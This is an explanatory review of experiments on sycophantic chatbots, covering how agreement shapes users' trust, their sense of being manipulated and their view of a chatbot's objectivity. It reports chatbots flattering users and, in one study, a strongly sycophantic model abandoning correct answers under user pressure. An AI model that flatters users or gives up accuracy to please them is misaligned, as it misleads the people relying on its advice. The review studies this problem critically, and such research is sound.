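These experiments had no human source, so they can't show that agreement improves a machine's image more than a person's. In Maier and colleagues' donation chats, the more people felt that the adviser agreed with and reassured them, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was. The correlation was −0.41 for chatbots and −0.40 for humans, so agreement seems to reduce suspicion of both about equally.

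The correlation with rationality, which was measured with questions that mention objectivity and logic, was weaker. It was 0.11 for chatbots, which could be due to chance, and 0.27 for humans. If people had mistaken ChatGPT's agreement for objectivity, we would expect a stronger correlation for chatbots. Agreement seems to have made people less suspicious of the chatbot's motives without making them think much better of its reasoning.

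### A chatbot that tries to be objective

If people trusted chatbots mainly for their objectivity, instructing a chatbot to be more objective should make them trust it more. Naveed and Fain tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to value accuracy over agreement while staying respectful and helpful, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and one with no special instructions.

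The instructions greatly changed the model's behaviour. On questions about language research, where 50% agreement with the user would be neutral, the objective version agreed 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Without pressure, all the versions did about equally well on general knowledge.

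The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People trusted the objective version (3.73 out of 5) less than the ordinary one (4.26). They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with people so often.

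This is evidence against the idea that people trust a chatbot more when it is actually objective, but it is weaker evidence about perceived objectivity, which was not among the reported ratings. Participants may have thought the objective version was biased against them, or thought it was fair and disliked it anyway. The instructions changed both its tone and how often it agreed, and Naveed and Fain can't say which change lowered trust.

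The result seems to conflict with Hall's finding that Americans rate political answers highest when they have no slant. But Hall's raters judged answers to standard questions, and those answers didn't dispute anything the raters had said. In a conversation, an even-handed chatbot has to tell users when their argument is weak. People may prefer neutrality when they are only evaluating answers, but want agreement when discussing their own opinions.

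People ended up less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. So the objective version seems to have made some people think again, even though they trusted it less. This result is less certain once the researchers account for the number of outcomes they tested.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) added a neutral chatbot, which earlier experiments lacked. Both the sycophantic and neutral versions used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to support the user's views, while a second pass removed any validating language from each of the neutral version's replies.

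In the longest of the five studies, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. But they were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one.

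This suggests that in experiments without a neutral chatbot, part of the effect on certainty comes from disagreement making people less sure. In an additional study with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but these results raise the possibility that the harm is smaller when sycophantic replies are compared with impartial ones rather than hostile ones.

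Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot came closer to preferring it over friends and family for personal advice. The gap between the chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot, on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19). In separate analyses, feeling understood accounted for 59% of this difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and positive mood for 34%. These explanations overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such role for certainty. They describe the pathway as relational, meaning that people turned to the chatbot because of how it made them feel rather than what it made them believe.

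They reached a similar conclusion when they let 500 people choose a chatbot. Each person described a personal situation to all three kinds, which were unlabelled, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% of them. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

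These answers conflict with the claim that people confuse agreement with objectivity. People who could compare chatbots and valued objective advice tended to pick the one that challenged them. Rathje's participants rated challenging chatbots as highly biased, but each used only one chatbot and so could not compare. They were also defending a political opinion, whereas someone asking for advice on a personal problem may expect to hear an opposing view. But Ibrahim and colleagues asked for reasons only after people had chosen, so supporters of the challenging chatbot may have wanted to justify an unusual choice.

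### Agreement as a rival explanation for trust

If agreement increases trust, it could explain some of the advantage that chatbots have over human advisers in open comparisons. The donation experiment allows a rough estimate. People felt that ChatGPT agreed with them more than the human advisers did (d = 0.63), and they trusted it more (d = 0.92). The correlation between perceived agreement and trust was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for humans. Multiplying the difference in agreement by each correlation gives the part of the trust gap that agreement might explain:

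0.63 × 0.22 ≈ 0.14 and 0.63 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24

That is about 15% to 26% of the gap, even if the correlation exists entirely because agreement increases trust. The estimate could be too low because imprecise ratings weaken correlations, but agreement is unlikely to be the main reason participants trusted ChatGPT more. Its longer and better-informed answers are a stronger explanation.

There is more evidence that agreeing with people makes a chatbot look neutral than that looking neutral gives its agreement extra weight. The interaction in study 2b fits the second effect but could also arise without it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, but it was arguing against the participants' beliefs. People examine arguments they dislike more closely than ones they welcome, so a reputation for neutrality may matter more when a chatbot disagrees with them than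 when it agrees.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect on agreement. It found that warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. To the extent that the warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, its influence did not depend on seeming objective. A user may know that a chatbot flatters everyone and still feel better about skipping a wedding after it endorses the decision.
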